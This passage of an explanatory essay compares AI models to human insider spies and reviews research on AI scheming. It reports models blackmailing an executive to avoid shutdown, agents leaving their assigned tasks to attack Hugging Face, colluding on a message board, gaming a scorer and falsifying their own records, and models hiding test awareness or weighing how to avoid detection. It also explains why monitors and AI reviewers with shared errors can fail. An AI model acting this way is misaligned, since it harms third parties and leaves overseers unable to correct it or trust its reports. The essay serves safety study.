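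The recordings are unusually good evidence because the men were speaking among themselves, after the war in Europe was lost. But they still had reasons to be less than fully honest, since they were learning that the Allies had beaten them, and a moral refusal was easier to accept than a scientific defeat. Max von Laue, one of the ten, wrote in 1959 that his colleagues had worked out their version of events in conversations at the table, and that he had heard nobody raise an ethical point of view at the time.

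Walker's account seems the most likely, because it explains the small budget without assuming a secret plan or an extraordinary blunder. It doesn't exclude some private reluctance, which would have had few consequences for a physicist once the army had lost interest. Deliberate underperformance can produce the same wrong estimates and modest requests as honest error, and even months of secretly recorded conversations did not settle to everyone's satisfaction which had occurred here. The same difficulty arises with AI models that may be underperforming deliberately.

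### Operation Merlin

Early in 2000 the CIA had a Russian scientist living in the United States, code-named Merlin, deliver plans for part of a nuclear weapon to Iran's mission in Vienna. The CIA had altered the plans so that they would not work, hoping that Iranian engineers would waste time on them.

The public knows about the operation mainly because of a leak. The journalist James Risen described it in his book *State of War* (2006). The government later prosecuted Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer who had handled Merlin, as Risen's source. The trial in January 2015 put CIA cables and testimony about the operation on the public record. The jury convicted Sterling, who has always denied being the source, and the judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison.

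The trial confirmed the outline of the operation but left its quality in dispute. According to Risen, Merlin quickly noticed that something was wrong with the plans and hinted at this in a letter he left with them. Risen thought the operation might even have helped Iran, because engineers who found the flaws could have learned from the rest of the package. CIA witnesses at the trial denied that the operation was reckless and said they had planned it carefully. The jury had to decide only whether Sterling had disclosed secrets, so its verdict doesn't show who was right about the flaws.

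Risen's fear was reasonable even if he was wrong about Merlin. Anyone who sends altered plans has to judge how much the recipient knows. If the flaws are too obvious, a competent engineer will find them and be left with a largely correct design and a good reason to distrust the sender. The Soviet team that corrected the British mine manuals in 1941 benefited similarly.

Merlin may also have been unusually hard to fool, since he had worked in the Soviet weapons program. A less experienced engineer might have missed the flaws he reportedly saw, and so might an unsuspecting expert who only glanced at the plans. No public evidence shows that Iran built anything from the plans, or that anyone there found the flaws.

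The operation also caused trouble for international inspectors, whom it was never meant to deceive. In February 2015 Bloomberg reported, citing Western diplomats, that the trial might lead the inspectors to reassess some of their evidence about Iran's suspected weapons work. They now had to consider whether a suspicious document had come from Iranian scientists or from the CIA.

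## Whether AI models resemble human insiders

Iran's engineers had an obvious reason to be wary of nuclear plans from a stranger. Fuchs and the staff who falsified aluminum results in Oregon were harder to guard against because they had authorized access and other people relied on their work. An insider is anyone or anything with authorized access that could be misused. Since 2025, several security specialists have argued that AI models fit this description as well as people do.

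### The case for the comparison

*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) starts from personnel security, the practice of deciding which employees to trust. Paul Martin used to direct security for the UK Parliament, and Sarah Mercer studies AI at the Alan Turing Institute. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and note that the definition works equally well if "person" is replaced with "entity".

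Human insiders can be described by five characteristics: how deliberately they act, how much an outsider directs them, how well they hide what they do, when they turned, and how much access they have. The same characteristics can describe an AI model. For example, a model might already have a hidden fault when an organization installs it, or it might acquire one in a later update. Most known human insiders turned after they were hired, but Fuchs was already a spy when he joined the American project.

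Martin and Mercer also look for equivalents of background checks for AI models. They loosely compare a model card, the developer's description of a model, to a résumé; the country that produced the model to an applicant's nationality; and its training data to the people an applicant associates with. They acknowledge that none of the usual checks carries over directly, and that many personnel security practices have little evidence behind them even for people. Personnel security can therefore suggest precautions for AI, but its long experience is weak evidence that they would work.

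In June 2026, the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research told the US government in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) that the insider risk from AI models is "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people. A misaligned model has goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. Pistillo and colleagues argue that insider risk requires only authorized access and actions that damage national security, and that models now have the access. The US military runs models on classified networks, and its GenAI.mil service has had more than 1.3 million users.

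The official definitions that Pistillo and colleagues rely on include accidental harm, so they cover a model that makes mistakes as well as a careless clerk. The claim that models fit these definitions is therefore hard to dispute, but it is weaker than it sounds. A leak does the same damage whether a model or a person caused it, but the two may have acted for quite different reasons, and a precaution that stops one may miss the other. Pistillo and colleagues also caution that misbehavior in laboratory tests doesn't necessarily predict misbehavior in use. They make a stronger practical point, that most of the government's insider rules refer to "a person" or "personnel" and so may not cover models at all.

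Graves, writing from a counterintelligence standpoint, sets a stricter threshold. She considers a model a counterintelligence problem when it has trusted access, some discretion, and enough influence to shape what an institution believes, while its workings remain hard to inspect. She classes invented facts as an accuracy problem and break-ins by outsiders as a cybersecurity problem.

The closest human parallel Graves draws is with Kim Philby, who rose to head the anti-Soviet section of British intelligence. He stole secrets and was also in a position to influence how Britain understood the Soviet Union. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years AI "co-workers" would help the agency's analysts draft key judgments. Graves points out that if such a model proved unreliable, its developer could fix it, but the agency would still have to find every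 report it had influenced. The Manhattan Project's security officers spent most of their effort protecting the confidentiality of the work, while Graves is concerned with its integrity as well.

### Unintended goals, planted loyalties and plain error

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) imagined a robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write code for its products. An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as running programs. The paper sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance of unacceptable harm over three months, and allots half of it to human malice, a quarter to scheming by the agent and a quarter to mistakes. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are targets not derived from evidence, but the division is useful because each cause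 calls for a different response.

A model can acquire unintended goals from training even if no one tampers with it. Developers reward the model for results that score well, and it may learn to pursue the score in ways they never wanted.

An outsider could also plant a loyalty or a fault in a model. Martin and Mercer suggest that a hostile state might arrange for an organization to acquire a compromised model, or might manipulate a sound one already in use. They cite experiments in which researchers trained models to change their behavior on a certain date. Later safety training didn't fully remove the deception. The experiments don't show that anyone has planted such a fault in a model on the market.

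AI models sometimes give false answers with complete confidence, and they can do so by mistake, without a goal or a plot. Martin and Mercer wrote in April 2025 that such models neither know nor care whether their output is true, so a misleading answer need not be deceitful. They also noted that people may trust a model too much because it is nearly always right, which would make a rare but damaging falsehood easier to miss.

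Most of the Army's 1,500 wartime leaks were careless talk, which it could address with reprimands and reminders, but these would not have stopped Fuchs. A single incident can also have several causes. Barrett and colleagues assign each harm to its main cause, but they say they haven't tested this rule on mixed cases, and the best-documented incident so far is one of them.

### Anthropic's blackmail simulations

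In June 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers in fictional companies. According to a summary reposted by beSpacific, each model had a harmless business goal, access to sensitive information and the ability to send emails on its own. The researchers then introduced either a plan to replace the model soon or a new company direction that conflicted with the model's goal.

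In the best-known version, Claude read in the company's email that an executive named Kyle was having an affair and planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown. The highest blackmail rate for any model was 96 percent, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. In other versions, models leaked confidential information.

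*Agentic Misalignment* explains that Anthropic's researchers deliberately left the models no harmless way to achieve their goals. When ethical options were available, models generally preferred them. At the time, Anthropic knew of no cases of such harmful behavior in real use. The 96 percent therefore measures how often one model took a harmful option after researchers had closed off the others, not how often an office assistant would blackmail someone.

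According to Graves, Anthropic reported in May 2026 that a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had a blackmail rate "near zero". The company most recently attributed the original behavior to models learning from the internet, which contains decades of fiction about machines that resist being switched off. Training Claude on examples of correct behavior made no noticeable difference, but training it on the reasons for that behavior worked far better.

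The ability to retrain a model is an advantage over human insiders, since no one could have retrained Fuchs. But a low rate of misbehavior in a famous scenario is weaker evidence of how a model will behave in situations nobody has thought to test. A model might also behave well because it recognizes the scenario as a test, and Anthropic has since found other Claude models treating their situation as a test without mentioning it in their output.

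### The objection from ape language research

A month after Anthropic's study, twelve researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute argued in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) that work of this kind was too weak to support strong claims in either direction. They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers had raised the animals almost as their own children and recorded their most impressive signs. The psychologist Herbert Terrace worked with his own chimpanzee, Nim, whose most famous "sentence" was sixteen signs that repeatedly asked for an orange. Terrace then reviewed every interaction with Nim and found that the trainers had been prompting the chimpanzee without realizing it.

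Summerfield and colleagues found four faults in research on scheming: reliance on anecdotes, a lack of control conditions, unclear theories, and language that exaggerated the findings. In one widely repeated anecdote, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker online and lied to him by claiming to be blind. But a researcher had suggested the hiring service, and operated the website because the model couldn't browse.

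The critics also thought that menacing stories made ordinary results look sinister. Researchers have told a model to solve as many problems as possible and also to shut itself down, and then reported that it sometimes resisted shutdown. A model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, may waver in the same way, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity. The critics compared a model in a fictional scenario to an actor playing a gangster, whose performance doesn't reveal how he behaves at home.

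The blackmail study was one of their main examples, because its researchers had acknowledged putting the model under strong pressure and ruling out alternatives. A member of Anthropic's alignment team later gave this criticism some support by saying that the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). A demonstration designed to be memorable can be genuine, but it is poor evidence of how common the behavior is.

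Summerfield and colleagues wanted better evidence of scheming, though they didn't argue that it was impossible, or even unlikely in future models. To satisfy them, researchers would have to observe misbehavior they had not set up themselves, measure how often it happened, and rule out more ordinary explanations, such as a model following instructions.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing agents on hacking tasks when many of them attacked a real company, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and one from the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate. The three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, along with about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

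METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of these joined the attack, even though they recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks. The agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the test. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Agents also looked for ways to alter the records of their own work, and about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained falsified entries, all on a small scale.

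No outsider had persuaded the agents to do it. The people who built the test had made honest mistakes. The agents wrongly believed the scorer would check how they got their answers, and they wanted a passing score they couldn't earn.

This answers much of the objection. Nobody had invented a story for the agents to act out, and the victim was real. The investigators worked from thousands of records and tried to count what they found. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, wrote in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had seen reports of agents leaving notes for each other and thought the reports might be garbled.

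The incident only partly answers the question. It was an accident rather than an experiment, so there was no control group. The agents were also working on hacking tasks, which makes an attack less surprising than it would be from an office assistant. But following instructions is a poor explanation for why agents attacked a company while noting that this was not part of their task. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so only a small share of them joined the attack, and METR's analysis covers only agents that had used the unauthorized message board.

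Whether this counts as scheming depends partly on the definition. The agents covertly worked toward a goal that OpenAI didn't intend, and tried to make the result look legitimate to the automated scorer. Hiding from people would be a spy's first concern, but the agents only rarely seemed motivated to do it, according to a heading in METR's report quoted in LessWrong's discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*.

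OpenAI chose the investigation's dates and questions and could remove non-public information. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing from OpenAI and acknowledged that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. Some LessWrong readers concluded that the report couldn't be called independent. OpenAI published its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), and METR didn't verify it. These limits give good reason to suspect that more happened than METR could report. They cast much less doubt on what it did report, since OpenAI had little to gain from exaggerating an attack by its own agents.

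Other companies besides OpenAI had such problems. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic knew of no real cases in June 2025, but in October 2026 it published a report on unintended actions by Claude during evaluations and internal use.

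### What GLM-5.3 adds

Apollo Research published *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) the same month. While reading transcripts from standard tests of the language model GLM-5.3, Højmark and Newman noticed that its written reasoning occasionally included passages about how its actions would affect later training. In some cases the reasoning was that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely in future.

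A model that expected training to remove its bad goals could use this kind of reasoning to protect them, by behaving well until training was over. Researchers had seen something similar in earlier experiments, after telling the model how its answers would affect its training. Højmark and Newman weren't trying to produce the behavior, and the tests in which it appeared didn't mention training or future models, so it can't be explained by the tests telling the model about its training.

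In their examples, GLM-5.3 seemed to protect what it took to be its developers' goals. Their best guess is that this habit grew out of elaborate reasoning during training about how to earn rewards. Examples picked from many transcripts can show that a model is capable of such reasoning, but not how often it would change what the model does, so the complaint about anecdotes still holds on that point.

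The reasoning is also hard to interpret. OpenAI found that by the end of one stage of training, a model reasoned about its tests in such convoluted ways that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was being tested.

By late 2026, there was good evidence that models sometimes break rules to reach a goal without anyone steering them to do so. None of these studies found a model that had kept a hidden purpose through years of useful work, as Fuchs did from 1941 to 1949.

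### Motive

Britain's National Protective Security Authority teaches that an insider needs capability, opportunity and motivation. Barrett and colleagues assume that the AI agent is misaligned and ask whether the company's controls would stop it. This is prudent for a company that can't tell what its agent's goals are, but it leaves out motivation, which is where models and spies differ most.

Fuchs acted on political convictions he had formed before he knew anything about atomic bombs. Greenglass shared those convictions, and also accepted $850. Graves notes that models don't betray anyone for money, ideology or ego, or under coercion. This makes a model easier to trust in one respect, because a foreign intelligence officer can't recruit it with bribes or threats.

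But the agents that attacked Hugging Face didn't need any of these motives. As far as METR could tell, they were trying to pass the test they had been given. Even a thorough search for outside loyalties would have found nothing, because the motive came from the assignment. Frustrating work would never have turned most people at Los Alamos into spies, but an impossible task may be enough to make a model misbehave.

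Fuchs also had a reason to do good work, because he wanted Moscow to have a design that worked. An AI agent that pursues only a high score has no such reason to give a correct answer if a wrong one would pass. Such an agent is a greater danger to an integrator who depends on the work than a physicist who copies a sound report for someone else.

Fear of punishment also works differently for AI models. Fuchs knew he could go to prison, and Pash thought he could rely on Oppenheimer's concern for his own future. Martin and Mercer think it is unclear whether an AI system could meaningfully be held accountable. When they discuss deterrence, they mean deterring people who might tamper with a model, not the model itself.

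### Private lives and outside handlers

Investigators can look for clues in a person's life outside work, but a model has no such life, and no friends or bank account. MI5 asked the police in Birmingham whether Fuchs had come to notice for his politics, and living far beyond his salary helped to expose Aldrich Ames. However, an organization can in principle record everything that a model reads and writes, whereas nobody was listening when Fuchs went for walks with Ursula Beurton.

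This makes a model easier to watch than Fuchs, provided that the records are accurate and somebody reads them. The falsified transcripts at OpenAI show that records can be inaccurate. Reading them also takes a lot of work. METR's researchers couldn't read even one week of the agents' activity themselves, and had to hand much of the analysis to other AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

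A more serious problem for detection is that a model pursuing an unintended goal of its own has no handler. All four known Los Alamos spies were exposed through their links to Soviet intelligence, but with such a model there are no telegrams to decode and no courier who might confess. If outsiders had planted a loyalty in the model, they could expose it by defecting or making a mistake. The comparison with spies therefore works best for planted loyalties, but the incidents of 2025 and 2026 all involved unintended goals.

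In 1943 the Army accepted Britain's assurance about Fuchs without asking what it was based on. A company that uses an AI model today is in a similar position. Barrett and colleagues report that developers don't give their customers safety cases, which are structured arguments backed by evidence, even though customers would need them to build arguments about their own systems. A model can also change with each update, so an assurance about one version may not apply to the next.

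### Identical copies

AI models are much easier to vet than human insiders because a developer can run thousands of copies of a model. Nobody could have sent Fuchs to Los Alamos a thousand times, with a different temptation each time, to see what he would do, but a developer can do roughly this with a model. Martin and Mercer point out that models are endlessly patient test subjects. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog*, the company's pre-release audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company openly. A model that concealed its sabotage would presumably be harder to catch.

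Copies of an AI model are much less useful for checking one another. The military's two-person rule works because two workers chosen independently are very rarely both disloyal. But suppose that one model in 500 (an invented figure) has a serious hidden fault. Two copies of the same model will both have it in one case in 500, the same risk as using one copy. The second copy might still catch a random mistake by the first.

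The attack on Hugging Face also showed that separate agents can cooperate quickly. More than 50 of them found the main message board within hours of the first message posted there. One agent took charge of much of the work, and METR estimates that it issued about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. By contrast, Fuchs and Hall worked at the same laboratory for a year or more, and neither learned that the other was a spy.

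Agents with the same training didn't all behave the same way. One of them looked at what another was doing to Hugging Face, called it "malicious activity" in its reasoning, and didn't take part. A developer therefore can't assume that a fault in one copy will appear in all of them, or that one copy's good behavior proves the rest are safe.

METR's own investigation had the problem of related checkers. METR relied mostly on a model called GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts, and Sol had played a minor part in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials and described its actions misleadingly. The agent analyzing the transcript didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analyzing agent suggested that the first analysis might have been too harsh. METR saw no specific evidence that either had done this on purpose, though a human investigator who made excuses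 for a suspect trained at the same school would at least arouse suspicion.

Martin and Mercer recommend using models from different vendors to check each other. This should help, but the benefit may be limited. Models from different companies learn from much of the same internet text, and in Anthropic's 2025 simulations every developer's models misbehaved at least some of the time. According to Fortune (2025), the researchers took this consistency as a sign of "a more fundamental risk" rather than a quirk of any one company's methods.

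### Reading a model's internal activity

Fuchs said he had divided his mind into two compartments, and his colleagues saw only one. Graves thinks AI models differ from human spies here in a helpful way. A model's internal activity consists of numbers, and its developer can record all of them, but it is difficult to work out what they mean.

The reasoning that many models write out before they answer is the easiest thing to read, and it was a major source of evidence about both the OpenAI agents and GLM-5.3. Martin and Mercer warn against taking it as a literal record of how a model reached its answer, and add that people's explanations of their own decisions aren't always accurate either. Written reasoning is also becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving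 problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Researchers have therefore tried to read the internal numbers directly. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used two additional models to translate the numbers into ordinary language. The first takes the numbers from one point in the original model's processing and writes a description of them. The second attempts to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. The researchers train the two models together to make the reconstruction as close as possible to the original. If it is close, the description must have contained much of the information in the numbers.

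Nothing in this training directly rewards a description for being true, or even for making sense to a human reader, but the researchers found that the descriptions became more informative as training went on. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used the method to examine it and found cases in which the model seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Other techniques supported this finding. In a separate trial, AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned. Agents with the translation tool did better than those using other methods.

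In a more worrying case that Graves describes, Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation suggested it was considering how to avoid detection. Someone reading only its answers might well have missed this. The closest equivalent investigators have had for people is the polygraph, which Ames passed.

Anthropic already runs monitors based on translating models' internal activity, but its interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense. Lindsey writes that the team once aimed mainly to understand models completely, but now concentrates on research that could improve safety within about six to eighteen months. Google DeepMind's researchers had turned away from fully reverse-engineering models a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*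 (2025).

For now, these translations resemble the Venona telegrams more than a confession. The telegrams were incomplete and easy to misread, but they gave the FBI leads. A translated thought could also give an investigator a lead, as long as somebody looks for other evidence before clearing or condemning the model.

Even this requires access to the model. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the internal model that was mainly responsible and barred its own researchers from using it, so METR couldn't question it. In 1950, by contrast, a British official with technical training was able to ask Fuchs what he had given away.

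## What changes when a design tool may be adversarial

Los Alamos, where Fuchs worked, now leads AI projects for the Genesis Mission, a national program that uses AI to speed up research and also covers nuclear weapons. In November 2025 President Donald Trump ordered the Department of Energy, which looks after the country's nuclear arsenal, to lead the program. Its goal, according to the department's *Genesis Mission* page, is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. All 17 national laboratories take part, and their partners include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

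The program has grown quickly. In July, *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump's Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reported that Los Alamos and Sandia, another weapons laboratory, would lead 13 projects on subjects such as fusion energy and nuclear fuel. By October the first year's total had reached 297, according to *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (Department of Energy, 2026). Darío Gil, the mission's chief, has disputed reports that his office is diverting research funds to the mission, according to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026).

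Most of the Genesis Mission's work is civilian. Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* counts seven of the 26 published research challenges as related to nuclear weapons and national security. They include searching records of old weapons tests, helping to run experiments, and speeding up the handoff from weapons designers to manufacturers. Its count omits a challenge on materials for "strategic deterrence", which would bring the total to eight.

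Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford University, told the magazine that nobody is proposing to let AI decide on a nuclear launch. He regards AI as the next step in a long history of using computers in weapons work. But he warned that many people think of AI as an oracle that can tell them the truth, "and it can't".

### Who checks the output

The Department of Energy calls the Genesis Mission "AI for discovery, not automation", and its plans for human checking vary by task. In its plans for quantum computing, AI generates and verifies new algorithms while scientists interpret and validate the results. For nuclear emergencies, the department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* calls for "auditable human-approval workflows", which would presumably leave a record of who approved what.

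The plan for weapons materials gives AI a larger role. Simulations would screen candidate materials, robotic laboratories would test them, and software would assemble the evidence that a material is fit for use. AI agents would also invent and test methods of purifying plutonium and "deliver only the best options to scientists for review", cutting the process from months to days. The department also hopes to "significantly reduce the need for extensive qualification testing", the tests that show a material is fit for use. It says it can do this without sacrificing safety or oversight.

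People would still make the final decision, but they would choose among options that the AI agents had already selected. In the wartime calculations, by contrast, the leading scientists collected the human computers' answers and decided for themselves which were valid. Letting honest agents narrow the options is a sensible way to save time, because nobody can read everything they produce. But a scientist who sees only the agents' selection can't easily tell whether they threw away a better option. That missing information makes it harder to notice when agents are adversarial, meaning that they work toward a goal opposed to their users'.

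No public evidence suggests that any tool in the Genesis Mission has behaved this way, and evidence of scheming by AI models in general is still limited. But the department is deciding how much testing and review to replace, so it matters how well each kind of check would work against an adversarial tool.

### Random faults and chosen faults

Suppose a part fails at random one time in a hundred. It has a 99 percent chance of passing a single test, so its chance of passing 300 independent tests is 0.99^300, or about 5 percent. The tests therefore have about a 95 percent chance of revealing the fault. An engineer can calculate this without knowing what causes the fault.

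If the part fails only in conditions that the tests leave out, it will pass all 300 tests. More tests of the same kind would add no assurance, because the calculation assumed that every test had the same chance of producing a failure.

Engineers can make their tests resemble real use, but the rarer a dangerous condition is, the less likely these tests are to include it. If it occurs once in 10,000 uses, 300 realistic tests have about a 3 percent chance of including it. That may be acceptable for a part that fails harmlessly, but not for one whose failure destroys the whole system.

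Accidental faults can be hidden in the same way, as the one in Apollo 13's oxygen tank was, but that took an unlucky series of mistakes by several organizations. Ordinary testing finds most accidental faults because most aren't so well hidden. An adversary who knew what the tests covered could deliberately put a fault where they wouldn't find it.

Passing a test should therefore reassure an engineer much more about accidents than about sabotage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new part has a 10 percent chance of containing a random fault and a 1 percent chance of containing one that somebody deliberately placed where the tests would not find it. After the part passes 300 tests, the chance of the random fault falls to about 0.5 percent, while the chance of the deliberate one rises slightly, to 1.1 percent. The part is much safer than before, but a deliberate fault is now about twice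 as likely as an accidental one.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure of 1 percent. An engineer might reasonably use a far smaller number for a supplier with a long record and stop worrying. Nobody yet knows what number to use for an AI tool, and a long run of good results can't establish it if the tool might behave differently when the stakes are higher.

### Reviewers with the same blind spot

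Projects also rely on review, which has a similar weakness. If three reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults independently, all three will miss a given fault only one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they share a blind spot and all miss the same 10 percent, the second and third reviewers will catch nothing that the first missed.

Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, but even a partly shared blind spot lets many more faults through. Suppose half of each reviewer's misses are faults that all three would miss, and the rest are unrelated. Together they will miss about 5 percent of faults, fifty times as many as the independent reviewers would, and nearly all of those will come from the shared half.

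*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 AI models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced a match one time in three. Models from the same company tended to make more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. An integrator who picks the best model from each of several companies may therefore get less variety than expected.

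More recent models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were unrelated. Two independent judges who are each wrong 8 percent of the time should both be wrong in about 0.6 percent of cases. At 7.7 times that rate, both would be wrong in about 5 percent.

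Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, took nine models from seven families and had them judge whether one sentence followed from another. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. By a standard formula, *n* judges with an average correlation *r* are equivalent to *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent judges, which here is about 2.2. Adding more judges of the same kind would barely help, because the formula never gives more than 1/*r*, or about 2.6.

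When all nine judges agreed, they were right 91 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of the same ability would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer. But Kohli counted an answer as right if it matched the majority of 100 people, and people often disagreed about these sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may have been reasonable readings that most people did not choose.

That explanation applies less to questions with firmer answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 percent of legal questions right, while the best single model got 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote provided no way to identify which one.

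These experiments measured mistakes by models that were not trying to deceive anyone, and none tested the checking of an engineering design. An adversarial tool that learned which mistakes its reviewers shared could do more harm than these averages suggest, but no public study has measured how much more.

Human experts share blind spots too. The physicists who met at Los Alamos in April 1946 all missed the flaws in the early ideas for a hydrogen bomb. Still, people seem to differ from each other more than models do, at least when they review scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of papers from *Nature* and related journals. Two AI reviewers of the same paper overlapped in 21 percent of their criticisms, and two human reviewers in 3 percent. These figures measure what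 reviewers find rather than what they miss, but reviewers who find the same problems are probably looking in the same places.

The same study gives a good reason to use AI reviewers anyway. The raters judged 60 percent of the best model's criticisms correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were about problems no human reviewer had mentioned. An AI reviewer can therefore add a lot to a human panel, though a second and third AI reviewer will probably add less.

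### How many traitors a group can tolerate

Computer scientists have studied a stricter version of this problem, in which some participants may lie on purpose. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease imagined generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, who then tell one another what they heard. Some of the generals, possibly including the commander, may be traitors. The loyal lieutenants must all do the same thing, and if the commander is loyal, they must follow his order.

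Three generals can't manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a loyal lieutenant hears "attack" from the commander, and the other lieutenant tells him the order was "retreat". The other lieutenant may be lying, in which case the loyal one must attack. Or the commander may be the traitor and have sent two different orders. The loyal lieutenant receives the same messages in both cases, so he must attack in both. But in the second case the other lieutenant is loyal too. By the same reasoning he obeys the order he received, and he retreats while his colleague attacks.

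A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant has three reports of the order, one from the commander and two from colleagues, and follows the majority. If one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant still has two true reports and only one false one. If the commander sends conflicting orders, the three loyal lieutenants pass them on honestly, so they all see the same set of reports and reach the same decision.

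Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved that this pattern holds in general. When messages are unsigned, a traitor can misreport what somebody else said, and agreement despite *m* traitors requires at least 3*m* + 1 participants, which means four for one traitor and seven for two. If everybody signs their messages with unforgeable signatures, the loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors, because a lieutenant can no longer lie about the commander's order.

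The theorem is useful only if someone can put an upper limit on the number of traitors. This is often possible when people or machines fail independently. Suppose each of ten participants has a 2 percent chance of being a traitor (an invented figure). A group of ten can tolerate three traitors, and the chance of four or more is about 3 in 100,000.

Copies of one model would probably share any hidden goal from training, so their failures aren't independent. With the same 2 percent figure, the chance of too many traitors is about 2 percent, hundreds of times higher than before. Using more copies or perfectly signing every message wouldn't lower it.

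This all-or-nothing calculation somewhat exaggerates the problem, because copies don't always behave identically, as when one OpenAI agent declined to join the attack on Hugging Face. The theorem also guarantees less than a design project needs. It lets loyal participants agree on what to do, but they can still agree on a bad design if they all start from the same wrong figure. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on automated peer review, similarly proposes that several agents that share a model or similar training data "would not count as independent confirmation".

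### The disagreement between Drexler and Yudkowsky

Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disagree about whether people could safely use such tools for very powerful designs. Both agree that the tools may be much more capable than their users, and that nobody should simply trust the tools' output.

Drexler thinks that people can combine bounded services safely if they keep the roles of proposer and critic separate. A dishonest proposal then succeeds only if every critic either misses the problem or colludes to hide it. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, he argues that people can make such collusion very difficult by using systems with different abilities, knowledge and tasks, and by giving them no lasting memory of one another.

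Yudkowsky doubts the conspiracy argument. In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), he argues that sufficiently intelligent systems could probably coordinate with one another, even if their users tried to play them off against each other. He also argues that people can't inspect the output of a much smarter system and work out what it will do in the world, because if they understood a plan well enough to foresee all its consequences, they could probably have come up with something like it themselves. In his view, people could not reliably check any design powerful enough to end the danger from AI.

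The research on shared errors weakens Drexler's case somewhat. His arrangement needs critics that differ in ways that matter, and the best models from different companies are more alike than their separate origins suggest. But models can make the same mistakes without sharing goals or planning to deceive anyone. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are more direct evidence against him, since they cooperated readily. However, most of them came from the same company and had closely related tasks, while Drexler was describing systems that people had deliberately made different and kept apart.

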